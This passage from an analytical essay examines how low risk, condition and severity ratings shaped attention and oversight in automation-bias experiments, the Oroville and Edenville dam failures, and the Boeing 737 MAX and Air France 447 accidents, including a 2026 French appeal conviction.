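In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

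| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These differences are much larger than any in the studies of stated prevalence. Even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, the figures combine suggestions that were too high with ones that were too low, so they don't isolate the effect of a low category. A reader can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer. The result shows that people rely heavily on a category attached to the item they are examining, which would make a falsely low one dangerous.

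Airport screeners were harder to mislead. For *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, helped by simulated software that put a red frame around possible explosives. For one group, the software's false alarms were all on harmless bags. For another, they were all "miscues", where the frame marked something harmless in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. A third group saw both kinds.

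Screeners who saw miscues, which are false warnings in the wrong place, missed knives about 8 percentage points more often. Miscues alone had no significant effect on how often they missed guns, which are easier to spot. A miscue tests something different from a low rating, but the result shows that a warning about one danger can make people worse at finding another. Similarly, a dam team watching for a named failure mode could overlook a different one nearby.

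The software also left 16 of the 64 bombs unmarked, which is closer to giving them a low rating. Screeners found between 90% and 93% of all bombs, depending on the group, so even if they found all 48 marked ones, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. They evidently didn't assume that a bag was safe because it had no frame. No group worked without the software, so we can't tell whether screeners would have found more of the unmarked bombs unaided. They had good reason to keep checking, because the researchers had told them how often the software was wrong, and they rated their trust in it at only about 3 out of 7.

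Graded alarms also give people a reason to keep thinking. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarm displays", which show how likely a problem is instead of just turning on or off. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a graded alarm with an on/off one among people who were also doing a second task. People with the graded alarm did better at both tasks and trusted the system more.

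This supports the idea that a good rating helps people divide their attention. But an operator who gets a weak alarm still learns that something has happened, whereas a low rating on a part usually gives the operator a reason not to check it. An alarm system also recalculates the likelihood from new readings, while a dam's failure mode may keep the same category for years.

### From short tasks to years of oversight

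Most of these experiments lasted between 20 minutes and two hours, and the targets were far more common than serious engineering faults. Huegli and colleagues put a prohibited item in 24% of their bags, while the figure at real checkpoints is about 2–4%, even with artificial threats added to keep screeners alert. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that the share of targets people find falls in proportion to the logarithm of prevalence, so each tenfold drop in prevalence lowers that share by about the same number of percentage points. If this pattern held for faults that appear once in thousands of inspections, engineers would miss an even larger share than the searchers did. That is a guess, because few experiments have tested frequencies below 1%.

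Other differences favour the engineer. Unlike a signal that flashes on a screen, a crack is still there at the next inspection, and a second inspector may see it. Inspectors also know that their work matters. Kunar and colleagues found that people with no medical training missed fewer cancers in mammograms after the researchers stressed the task's medical importance. This fits the formula, in which a greater penalty for a miss lowers the criterion. It also suggests that a low consequence rating could have the opposite effect, though the researchers didn't test that.

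Searchers in a laboratory also know what they are looking for, because they have seen the letter T or examples of the knives and tumours. An inspector may have to recognise a fault that nobody has described, on a structure that the inspector has passed as sound many times.

A downgrade may also affect new inspectors more than experienced ones. If Tai and colleagues' result holds outside the laboratory, inspectors who have spent years finding faults in a part will stay alert for a while after its rating falls. Their successors will have only the low rating and a run of inspections in which they found nothing, so they will expect no fault.

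## Dams: failure modes and structures rated as low concern

Inspectors at Oroville Dam in California had been judging the same cracked concrete sound since 1969. The state's Department of Water Resources (DWR) owns the dam, which at 770 feet is the tallest in the United States. When the reservoir gets too full, DWR opens the gates of the service spillway, a concrete chute more than 3,000 feet long. If the reservoir keeps rising, water flows over the emergency spillway, a concrete weir with only a natural hillside below it. Water first flowed over the emergency spillway in 2017.

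On 7 February 2017 the chute was carrying about a third of its record flow. Water got through cracks and joints in the floor, lifted a slab and washed away the weak rock underneath. DWR closed the gates to examine the damage and then limited the flow, partly because managers feared that high water in the river would flood the power plant. Four days later the lake rose over the emergency spillway. The overflow peaked at less than 4% of what the spillway was supposed to carry, but it eroded the hillside back toward the weir so fast that the weir was in danger of collapsing. The authorities evacuated about 188,000 people.

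### Three reviews of the same spillways

Teams of engineers had met three times since 2004 to list the ways Oroville Dam could fail. The Independent Forensic Team reviewed the records of all three meetings and interviewed many participants in the last one.

| Review | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | One day, 33 people | One failure mode, a leak through broken instrument tubes, rated Category IV |
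| 2009 | One day, 18 people | One more, at a tunnel outlet, also rated Category IV |
| 2014 | About two weeks, 33 people | 20 failure modes developed in full and 31 others ruled out as Category IV |

Neither of the first two reviews identified a spillway failure mode of concern. The 2014 team ruled out 31 failure modes, three of which were close to what happened in 2017. The closest, "Candidate F5", described water pressure or cavitation (damage from collapsing bubbles in fast water) stripping the concrete from the chute, after which the rock below would erode until the gates were undermined.

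The 2014 team listed four reasons to think F5 unlikely and none to think it likely: the concrete was in good condition, the rock was hard, large flows never lasted long enough to do much damage, and DWR had made minor repairs as recently as 2009. But DWR had patched the chute again in 2013. The Independent Forensic Team thought the reviewers might have mistaken year-old patches for five-year-old ones and so concluded that the repairs were lasting well.

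The mistake about the rock mattered most. Geologists who drilled at the site before construction found weathered rock tens of feet deep and warned that it would erode. The final geological report left out their detailed drilling logs. Later writers quoted its description of the fresh rock as "hard, dense", and some omitted that this applied only to unweathered rock. In 2005 three environmental groups used the original records to question the emergency spillway's safety. A DWR geologist replied in a memo that the bedrock "will not erode", but the attached drilling logs showed deep weathering. FERC received the memo and apparently didn't notice the contradiction. In a 2009 study, DWR assumed 3 to 4 feet of erodible soil, although the study's own table listed soft or weathered material down to 36.5 feet.

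The same geologist sat on all three review teams. In 2014 the outside consultants relied on DWR's staff for the geology, and the staff trusted the consultants to catch mistakes. Some participants remembered studying maps that clearly marked strongly weathered rock where the chute later broke. The participants had two weeks, a large budget and the relevant evidence, so haste doesn't explain the error.

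The team also considered only whether the loss of a slab could lead to erosion up to the gates and release the reservoir, and decided that it couldn't. The Independent Forensic Team accepted that this may have been correct. The reservoir wasn't released in 2017, but the service spillway still caused an emergency because DWR could no longer use it freely to control the lake. Category IV therefore applied to only one outcome, but someone who saw just the category could easily have assumed the chute was safe.

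Several of the ratings also depended on one another. The reviewers ruled out many problems with the service spillway's gates because the emergency spillway could take the water instead. They had no serious concerns about the emergency spillway because they believed the hillside was solid rock. If two structures each have a 1% chance of being much weaker than engineers think, the chance that both are weak is one in 10,000 when the errors are independent, but it could be close to one in 100 when both ratings depend on the same belief about the rock. At Oroville that belief was wrong, and both spillways failed to perform within a week of each other.

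### What the low ratings changed

The best-documented effect came from the label "routine maintenance", which nobody thought of as a risk rating. DWR gave its 2009 and 2013 chute repairs that label and so did not send them to the regulators for approval. This was normal practice in the United States. The engineers who designed the 2009 repairs knew about concrete but not about structures that carry fast water, and the patches soon began to fail. In 2013 DWR's own maintenance workers reused the 2009 specifications, and people told the Independent Forensic Team that the work may have been rushed.

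FERC convened its own panel after the failure. Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness*, agreed that the repairs were not critically reviewed because they were labeled as maintenance. They thought a more rigorous review might have shown why the cracks kept opening. That is plausible but uncertain, because FERC's staff already knew about the cracks. In 1995 they had advised DWR to map all the cracks and repairs. DWR did so over the following years, but nobody compared the results with the original geology.

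It is harder to show that expectation was a cause. Inspectors often looked at the chute only from the deck above the gates, where they could see the flat upper part but not the steep section that failed. They did this mainly because the chute was hard to enter. It had high walls and no ladders, and when the lake was high the gates leaked and made the floor slippery. In recent years DWR might have been able to work out a safe way to inspect it with its safety engineers, but it didn't try. This suggests that a closer look was a low priority, but the 2014 rating can't have created the habit, because reviewers had already stayed out of the chute in 1984, when it was slippery, and in 1989, because of operating restrictions.

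Staff at both of Oroville's regulators said the industry treated spillways as the "little brother" of dams. That attitude affected who attended the 2014 review. Structural engineers spent a lot of time on the gates and their anchors, but no specialist in spillway chutes was there to press for equal time on the concrete below. Hendron and colleagues noted that the gate structure and emergency weir together form a wall over 2,000 feet long that holds back part of the reservoir above a city of 20,000. They suggested that FERC formally treat the spillways as part of the high-hazard dam and require equally careful inspection and analysis.

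Ruling out F5 could have kept it out of later reviews, but this probably didn't contribute to the 2017 failure, since the next five-year review wasn't due until about 2019. Oroville also provides an earlier example of reassurance leading people to stop measuring. In 2000 DWR recommended abandoning the pressure gauges under the gate structure, partly because readings were getting harder to obtain and partly because the structure had "proven by past performance to be stable". The gate structure survived in 2017, so this decision didn't cause the failure either.

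A higher rating might have made little difference in the time available. Nobody expected an uncontrolled release of the reservoir, so the reviewers would never have put F5 in Category I. A Category II or III rating would have led them to recommend an investigation, but the Independent Forensic Team judged that DWR would probably not have carried it out before February 2017, because DWR had more urgent work. The US Army Corps of Engineers considered whether its own methods would have done better and concluded that its reviewers would probably have identified both spillway failure modes and also rated the risk low.

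DWR's confidence also long predated the rating. The Independent Forensic Team called the department "overconfident and complacent", though no more so than many large dam owners, and traced this partly to a belief that the "best of the best" had designed its dams. By one account, the spillways' principal designer had come straight from university and had never designed a spillway. Staff were also reassured by the long series of outside reviews, but reviewers often built on earlier reviewers' conclusions, so each reassuring report made the next one more likely.

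### Why more inspections would probably not have helped

The Independent Forensic Team found that more frequent inspections at Oroville would probably not have uncovered the problem, because DWR and others already knew of the warning signs and had accepted them as normal.

The drains under the chute's floor protruded into the concrete, leaving it 7 inches thick or less in places where the design called for at least 15. Cracks appeared above the drains within a month of the concrete being poured. When DWR first used the spillway in 1969, so much water came out of the drains that inspectors called the flow "mystifying". They correctly suspected that water was leaking through the floor, but there is no sign that anyone did much about it.

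Later reviewers were vigilant in the ordinary sense, since they kept noticing the cracks and other defects. The 1979 reviewer described the cracks as "frequent but probably unimportant". In 1989, reviewers wrote that unrepaired areas of hollow-sounding concrete posed no safety hazard. In 1994, reviewers found numerous places where old patches had failed and asked for better ones. In 2010, reviewers noted that the cracks followed the line of the drains.

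Signal detection theory helps to explain why their observations had so little effect. An inspector who thinks that sound chutes crack in the same way as unsound ones will give the cracks a strength of evidence, *L*, of about 1, so seeing them again hardly changes the estimated chance of trouble. Telling such an inspector to be more alert achieves little, because the inspector has misjudged what the cracks mean.

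Hendron and colleagues proposed a cause that better monitoring would have been more likely to detect. They suspected that leaking water had slowly carried away soil from beneath the floor for 50 years, until a slab settled by perhaps a few inches and left a lip that caught the fast-moving water. The Independent Forensic Team thought this less likely than a failure caused by uplift alone. If Hendron's panel is right, regular measurements of how much water the drains carried, and how cloudy it was, might have revealed the gradual loss of soil. DWR measured the flows in 1969 and then only sporadically from 2003. The panel admitted that the link between drain flow and damage would have been hard to recognise, especially as DWR had used the spillway only about ten times in 51 years.

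People might have found the weakness in the hillside by measuring something new or reading old records, but probably not by repeating the same visual inspection. The environmental groups had seen the problem in old records 12 years before the hillside eroded. During the emergency, DWR's engineers and geologists went back to the files, recognised within days how poor the rock was and argued strongly against letting the lake go over the weir. Managers overruled them because of the threat to the power plant, although the river was by then falling.

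### Edenville: "fair structural condition"

Edenville Dam in Michigan had a worse reputation than Oroville. Its spillways were too small for the extreme flood that FERC required it to withstand, and none of its three successive owners had enlarged them. FERC revoked the licence to generate power there in September 2018, which made the state responsible for the dam's safety. Two state engineers visited on 4 October. Pawloski (2018), in *Edenville Dam*, called the visit a "cursory inspection" and wrote that the dam was in "fair structural condition", with no visible deficiency likely to cause immediate failure.

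The Edenville Dam's rating is not entirely clear. Downtown Publications (2020), a local magazine publisher, reported that the state had rated the dam "poor". The Spicer Group, an engineering firm, later inspected it "by means of observation" for a local body that planned to buy it. According to Michigan Public's *New report confirms Edenville Dam didn't meet state standards before failure* (2020), the firm judged the dam "fair to poor" and found its spillway capacity too low.

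On 19 May 2020, after heavy rain, part of Edenville Dam's earth embankment collapsed in less than ten seconds. The flood destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) attributes the collapse to static liquefaction, in which loose, wet sand suddenly loses most of its strength without an earthquake. The builders in the 1920s had not compacted the sand as the specifications required, and had made the slope steep.

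Pawloski's memo seems to have been accurate about what an inspector could see. It includes photographs of the embankment that later gave way, which looked well maintained. But the lake was 4.1 feet below its normal level that day and about 5.5 feet above it at the time of the failure, so the inspectors had seen the embankment holding back almost 10 feet less water than it would have to.

A "fair" rating on FEMA's condition scale allows for a deficiency that only a rare flood would expose, but "poor", which also covers serious uncertainty, arguably fits Edenville better. EGLE, the state's environment department, said afterwards that it had been worried about the spillways and was waiting for a full study. It also said the 2018 visit was not meant to test whether the dam met safety standards.

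The "fair" rating may have made the state act less urgently, but that link is an inference. Bridge Michigan's *Feds revoked dam's license over safety issues* reported that regulators demanded no repairs in the 19 months between the inspection and the failure. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan should have protected public from unsafe Edenville Dam, experts say*, Hiba Baroud, who studies infrastructure risk at Vanderbilt University, objected that dangerous weather could come before officials finished. Officials evidently did not treat the 2018 inspection as final, since they were expecting the study in March 2020, though it didn't arrive until June.

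FERC's much harsher judgement hadn't made the dam safe either. An adequate spillway would have cost $5 million to $10 million, which the dams' income couldn't cover, and revoking the licence reduced that income further. France and colleagues emphasise this conflict more than anyone's inattention.

France and colleagues found that a 2005 review of Edenville's failure modes had counted the spillways' capacity among the factors that made overtopping "less likely". The spillways could pass roughly a 200-year flood, which has a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in any year. But that annual chance adds up to about 7% over the 15 years before the dam failed, and 22% over 50 years. The true chance of exceeding the spillways' capacity was higher, because the equipment could not safely raise the gates all the way. A sheet with only "more likely" and "less likely" columns has no place for these probabilities.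 France and colleagues thought that a better understanding of the risk might have made the upgrade more urgent.

Even so, water never flowed over the embankment before it failed. Owners and regulators had concentrated for decades on the size of the spillways, but the dam failed at a weak section of the embankment. Engineers had analysed the stability of only two cross-sections along about 6,000 feet of embankment, neither of them in the part that collapsed. France and colleagues calculated that an analysis of that part would have shown a stability well below the recommended safety margin. The owners could have afforded to flatten or support the slope there, as they had at other points. As with the miscues in the airport experiment, a serious rating for one problem may have drawn attention away from a part of the dam that had no rating.

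Investigators at both Oroville and Edenville concluded that visual inspections were not enough and that engineers need to re-examine the original design and construction. These conclusions are not fully independent, because John France and Irfan Alvi served on both teams. But the physical evidence at Edenville separately supports the point, since nobody can see the density of sand inside an embankment. Drilling had repeatedly shown that the sand was loose, yet engineers kept believing that the builders had compacted it until the 2005 team looked at the construction photographs.

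Engineers working on water-storage dams had rarely considered static liquefaction, although it was already a familiar danger at tailings dams, which hold mining waste. The worst recent case was at Brumadinho in Brazil, where a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. Brazil's official register had rated the dam's risk of collapse as low and the potential damage as high, and an outside auditor had declared it stable four months before the collapse. This does not show that the low rating made people at the mine less watchful, because the auditor's declaration alone could have reassured them.

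### What a hazard class decides

Hazard class describes the harm a failure would cause, whereas the ratings discussed so far mostly describe likelihood or condition. It has a more direct effect on attention because regulators use it to set inspection schedules. Michigan law requires an inspection every three years for high hazard potential dams, every four for significant ones and every five for low ones. If a visible fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay before the next inspection is a year and a half at a high-hazard dam and two and a half years at a low-hazard one.

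The type of review matters more for finding a hidden fault than the interval between reviews. States regulate over 90% of US dams. France and colleagues found that most states still rely heavily on visual inspections, and recommended periodic reviews of the original design and construction for state-regulated high-hazard dams. The US has more than 88,000 non-federal dams, of which over 15,000 are high-hazard, so even if every state adopted this recommendation, roughly 70,000 dams could go without such a review. This follows the graded approach, which is defensible if the dams are classified correctly.

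A dam's hazard rating can become too low when people move in downstream, which is called hazard creep. In Michigan, a low-hazard dam stays on a five-year inspection interval until somebody reclassifies it. The owner may also have no emergency plan, because the state requires one only for high and significant hazard dams.

The lack of an emergency plan could matter more than the two extra years between inspections. Nobody died or was seriously hurt when the Edenville and Sanford dams failed. Local officials had rehearsed an evacuation in 2019, and Midland County's emergency manager, worried by reports from the dam, began evacuating people the night before the collapse. Under one reading of the written plan, the manager should have waited until the dam failed. France and colleagues thought people could have died if the evacuation had been delayed that long, because the embankment failed so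 quickly.

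## Aviation: severity ratings that assume the crew will cope

At Edenville an emergency manager happened to react early, but aircraft engineers have to predict how pilots will respond to a failure before they can rate it. The FAA's severity scale takes the crew into account, so if engineers expect pilots to recognise the failure and deal with it quickly, they can rate it "major" instead of "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

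The rating then helps determine how much support those pilots get. A "major" rating allows the failure to happen more often than a more severe rating would. Developers can check the software less rigorously, designers can more easily do without a backup sensor, and the regulator can leave more of the review to the manufacturer. The rating also affects which procedures and training pilots receive. By reducing this support, a rating that assumes pilots will respond well can make them less likely to do so.

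Engineers can't avoid relying on pilots altogether. Almost any failure would be catastrophic if nobody flew the aircraft afterwards, and a scale with everything in its top category would be useless for setting priorities. But the pilots have to be very reliable. If a failure happens λ times per flight hour and a share *q* of crews can't cope with it, accidents happen at a rate of

λ × *q*

The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, and the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion. To keep accidents from major failures below the catastrophic limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 can fail to cope. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 trials in which every crew copes. Instead, they use a few simulator sessions and some general assumptions about pilots.

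### How MCAS came to be "major"

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. They tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

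MCAS worked only when pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. Pilots could counter it with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle of attack stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS would repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

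Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Boeing's engineers had moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. The company concluded that pilots would readily notice the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls or the dropping nose, and could then level the aircraft with the control column or the trim. If the problem continued, Boeing expected them to follow the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

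Boeing tested how pilots would respond to a moving stabiliser but left out the failed sensor. In a real failure, a false high reading from the sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which would vibrate the control column and falsely warn of a stall, and produce confusing warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB found none of these effects in Boeing's simulator tests or in the safety report it reviewed.

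According to *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021), the rating meant that MCAS didn't need a second sensor, because engineers can usually meet a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours with a single device. It also meant that the software needed only design assurance level C, which didn't require a detailed analysis of how each component's failure would affect the rest of the aircraft. That analysis could have revealed the extra warnings and cast doubt on the rating, which relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope.

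Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker. It used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the column.

### Ten seconds in a simulator

Boeing had early evidence that its assumption about pilots might be wrong. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2012 simulator test in which two Boeing pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn, which is more demanding than ordinary flight. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the failure and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the failure "catastrophic".

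An engineer then asked colleagues whether the failure should be rated catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing settled on "hazardous" for this kind of turn, assuming trained pilots who worked as a team. The choice between the two categories therefore depended on a difference of about six seconds, and it changed the permitted failure rate by a factor of 100. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would also have made it very hard to justify using one sensor.

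Boeing mentioned the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA about it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing about the slow reaction, the single sensor or the repeated activation. Teal could not have known from the word "major" that the rating depended on how fast pilots reacted.

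A higher severity category alone might not have led Boeing to add a second sensor, since it kept the single sensor despite rating the failure "hazardous" in a tightening turn. Airliners rarely make such turns, which may have made the stricter limit on the failure's probability easier to meet.

### The rating after the redesign

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised its maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed.

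Accounts differ on whether Boeing checked the rating again. Hampton and Daniels write that Boeing did no further simulator tests of the hazard because it considered the danger less serious at low speed. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change and kept the same category. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable because it comes from an official review of Boeing's safety analysis. But the re-evaluation didn't correct the main mistake, because Boeing still hadn't simulated the warnings that a failed sensor would cause.

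That June, Boeing's engineers had another opportunity to address the danger when a test pilot found MCAS working against attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. A review meeting then considered a faulty reading and decided that no redesign was necessary. According to the minutes, other systems such as the stick shaker would also be reacting, and MCAS was "small in comparison". Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had expected crews to manage with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The same assumption had produced the rating, and it led the engineers to dismiss a danger they had noticed.

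The regulator also knew too little to challenge the rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA and foreign regulators, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the more powerful version of MCAS. Information about the system had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that didn't work together. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the change many times, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in the information Boeing provided but no breach of the rules. If that is right, a manufacturer could follow the certification process and still leave the regulator knowing too little to challenge a rating.

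### Why pilots weren't told

Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. Most MAX pilots didn't learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

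The rating isn't the main explanation for this omission. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and Hampton and Daniels report that failing to do so could have cost Boeing $400 million with one airline alone. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as new would have a "greater certification and training impact". Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave Congress a different reason, saying that the manuals were meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary detail about its systems.

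Boeing would have had a financial reason to leave MCAS out whatever the failure's severity category, but the omission would have been harder to defend if the failure had been rated catastrophic. An internal email from 2014 shows that staff understood that warning the crew about a failure could lower its severity. The email concerned the opposite failure, in which MCAS didn't activate when needed. That failure was described as "minor" if a warning told the crew about it and "major" if nothing did.

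### What the crews faced

Three MAX crews faced a false angle-of-attack reading and unwanted MCAS activation. The first two flew the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive flights.

| | Earlier Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Warnings | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a general caution alert |
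| MCAS activations | Several before the crew stopped it | More than 20 | Four |
| Cutout switches | Used after several activations | Not used | Used after the second activation, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 on board died | All 157 on board died |

None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On Lion Air 610, the first officer tried to follow a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was a sensible reaction to the warnings but did nothing to stop MCAS. If only one crew in 10,000 were unable to cope with this failure, the chance of losing two aircraft in three such flights would be about 3 in 100 million.

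The Ethiopian crew came closest to doing what the rating assumed. After the first crash, the FAA had told MAX pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, and the crew turned off the electric trim. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. Hampton and Daniels explain that the aircraft was flying too fast for anyone to turn the manual trim wheel. The crew appears to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The rating therefore overestimated the aircraft as well as the pilots, because the expected response could come too late to work.

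The FAA also assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and counter it within about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance on recognition and reaction times, and noted that pilots in real accidents could take much longer. The NTSB reported that the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

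The "major" rating affected the Lion Air pilots through other people's decisions about sensors, analysis and review. It can't have made the pilots complacent, because they did not know about MCAS. An investigator who looked only at the pilots' attention would miss the rating's effect.

Before the FAA (2020) let the MAX fly again, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew performed an emergency procedure. Its review with Boeing also found a second, extremely unlikely computer failure in which safety had depended on pilots responding in time. Boeing added a monitor to stop the faulty commands automatically.

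### Air France 447: a rating that didn't rise

Boeing misjudged the danger on the 737 MAX before the aircraft entered service. In the case of Air France flight 447, the manufacturer and regulators had years of incidents they could use to reconsider a rating.

The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. At cruising altitude over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots realised they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly normally. It stalled and hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

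The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines and controls worked throughout. The danger of this failure depended almost entirely on how the crew responded.

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, states that Airbus classified a sudden drop in airspeed readings as "major", on the principle that pilots would be trained in the relevant procedure. But a 2004 evaluation of the A330 by European regulators found no need for specific training in failures of this kind, so the rating relied on training that the regulators had not made compulsory.

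Certification also didn't consider what each airline taught. Air France's simulator exercise took place at low altitude, where the aircraft has more margin before a stall. The airline's pilots said they expected the failure during the exercise and felt little or no surprise. They saw inconsistent speeds without any alarm, whereas the crew of flight 447 saw a rapid series of messages, none of which identified the airspeed problem. Neither copilot had practised the procedure or flown manually at high altitude.

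### Why replacing the probes stayed optional

Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 incidents on A330s and A340s in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes. Nine of these happened in 2008. Each time, Airbus concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and it kept the "major" rating. The approved procedure did not require failures in this category to be reported to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

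EASA took over the A330 files in November 2005 and heard of no further cases on these long-range aircraft until September 2008, when it learned of two incidents from the French aviation authority rather than from Airbus. The head of Air Caraïbes, a small airline, had written to the French authority about the incidents and had decided to replace the probes on all the airline's A330s. The authority forwarded the letter and asked whether EASA would make the change mandatory.

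Airbus and EASA discussed the problem in December 2008 and again in March 2009. Airbus couldn't explain the sudden increase, but said the recent events had provided no new information. EASA asked for a yearly review to look for a trend. On 30 March, two months before the accident, EASA wrote that the rating remained "major" and that the situation did not require mandatory replacement.

The legal test for mandatory action helps explain this decision. EASA could order a change if it found an "unsafe condition", such as a large reduction in safety margins or a workload so heavy that a crew couldn't be relied on. This test is very close to the definition of a hazardous failure, so by keeping the failure's rating at "major", EASA had largely decided that the test was not met.

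Because the problem had a low rating, EASA learned of it late, much as NASA's choice of label kept foam loss off the agenda before Columbia's last flight. Earlier reporting might not have changed the result, though, because EASA confirmed the rating after learning of the incidents.

A mandatory order might also have come too late. When the French authority ordered airlines to replace an earlier type of A330 probe in August 2001, it gave them until the end of 2003. Air France began fitting the newer probes voluntarily and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The manufacturer's tests suggested that the newer type performed better in ice, but wind tunnels could not reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet. A higher rating might have helped more quickly by prompting high-altitude training or urgent warnings to pilots.

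### The 2026 conviction

French courts later considered whether under-rating this failure was a crime. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found that they had been careless but that nobody could show a certain causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum €225,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026).

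Boursorama, a French news site, reported that the judges found four kinds of negligence by Airbus, including underestimating the severity of the probe failure and not properly informing airlines. By the day of the crash, Airbus knew of 20 icing incidents at high altitude, four more than the BEA counted for the period to March 2009. The judges convicted Air France for failing to train pilots for the combination of failures they met, and for paying too little attention to crews' reports of similar incidents.

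The two courts disagreed mainly about causation. The appeal judges held that each fault that contributed to an accident could be grounds for guilt, even if it wasn't the only cause. They treated the companies' failures as part of a sequence that had left the crew unprepared. Under this ruling, a manufacturer can be criminally liable for underestimating a failure's severity even when the pilots' actions also contributed, though the ruling doesn't establish that a higher rating would have saved the aircraft.

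The court considered Airbus's warnings about these probes inadequate, but Airbus had told airlines about the general danger of unreliable airspeed. The BEA records about ten presentations on the subject that Airbus gave to its airline customers between 1998 and 2008. The one in 2008 covered the startle effect and the risk of stalling at high altitude.

Both companies have repeatedly denied the charges. After the verdict they announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which will consider questions of law and not the events in the cockpit.

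### "Crews had handled it before"

Manufacturers can reply that pilots had already shown they could handle these failures. No aircraft had strayed significantly from its flight path in the earlier airspeed incidents, and the BEA found that Airbus, Air France and the regulators thought the risk was under control because a procedure already existed. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing said that appropriate action by the crew would save the aircraft, and the previous crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault.

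This reply has some merit, since real emergencies are better evidence than a planned simulator exercise. But 16 safe outcomes are too few for much confidence. If one crew in ten failed to cope, 16 crews in a row would still succeed about 19% of the time, and 20 in a row about 12% of the time. With nine incidents a year, as in 2008, that failure rate would mean almost one accident a year on average.

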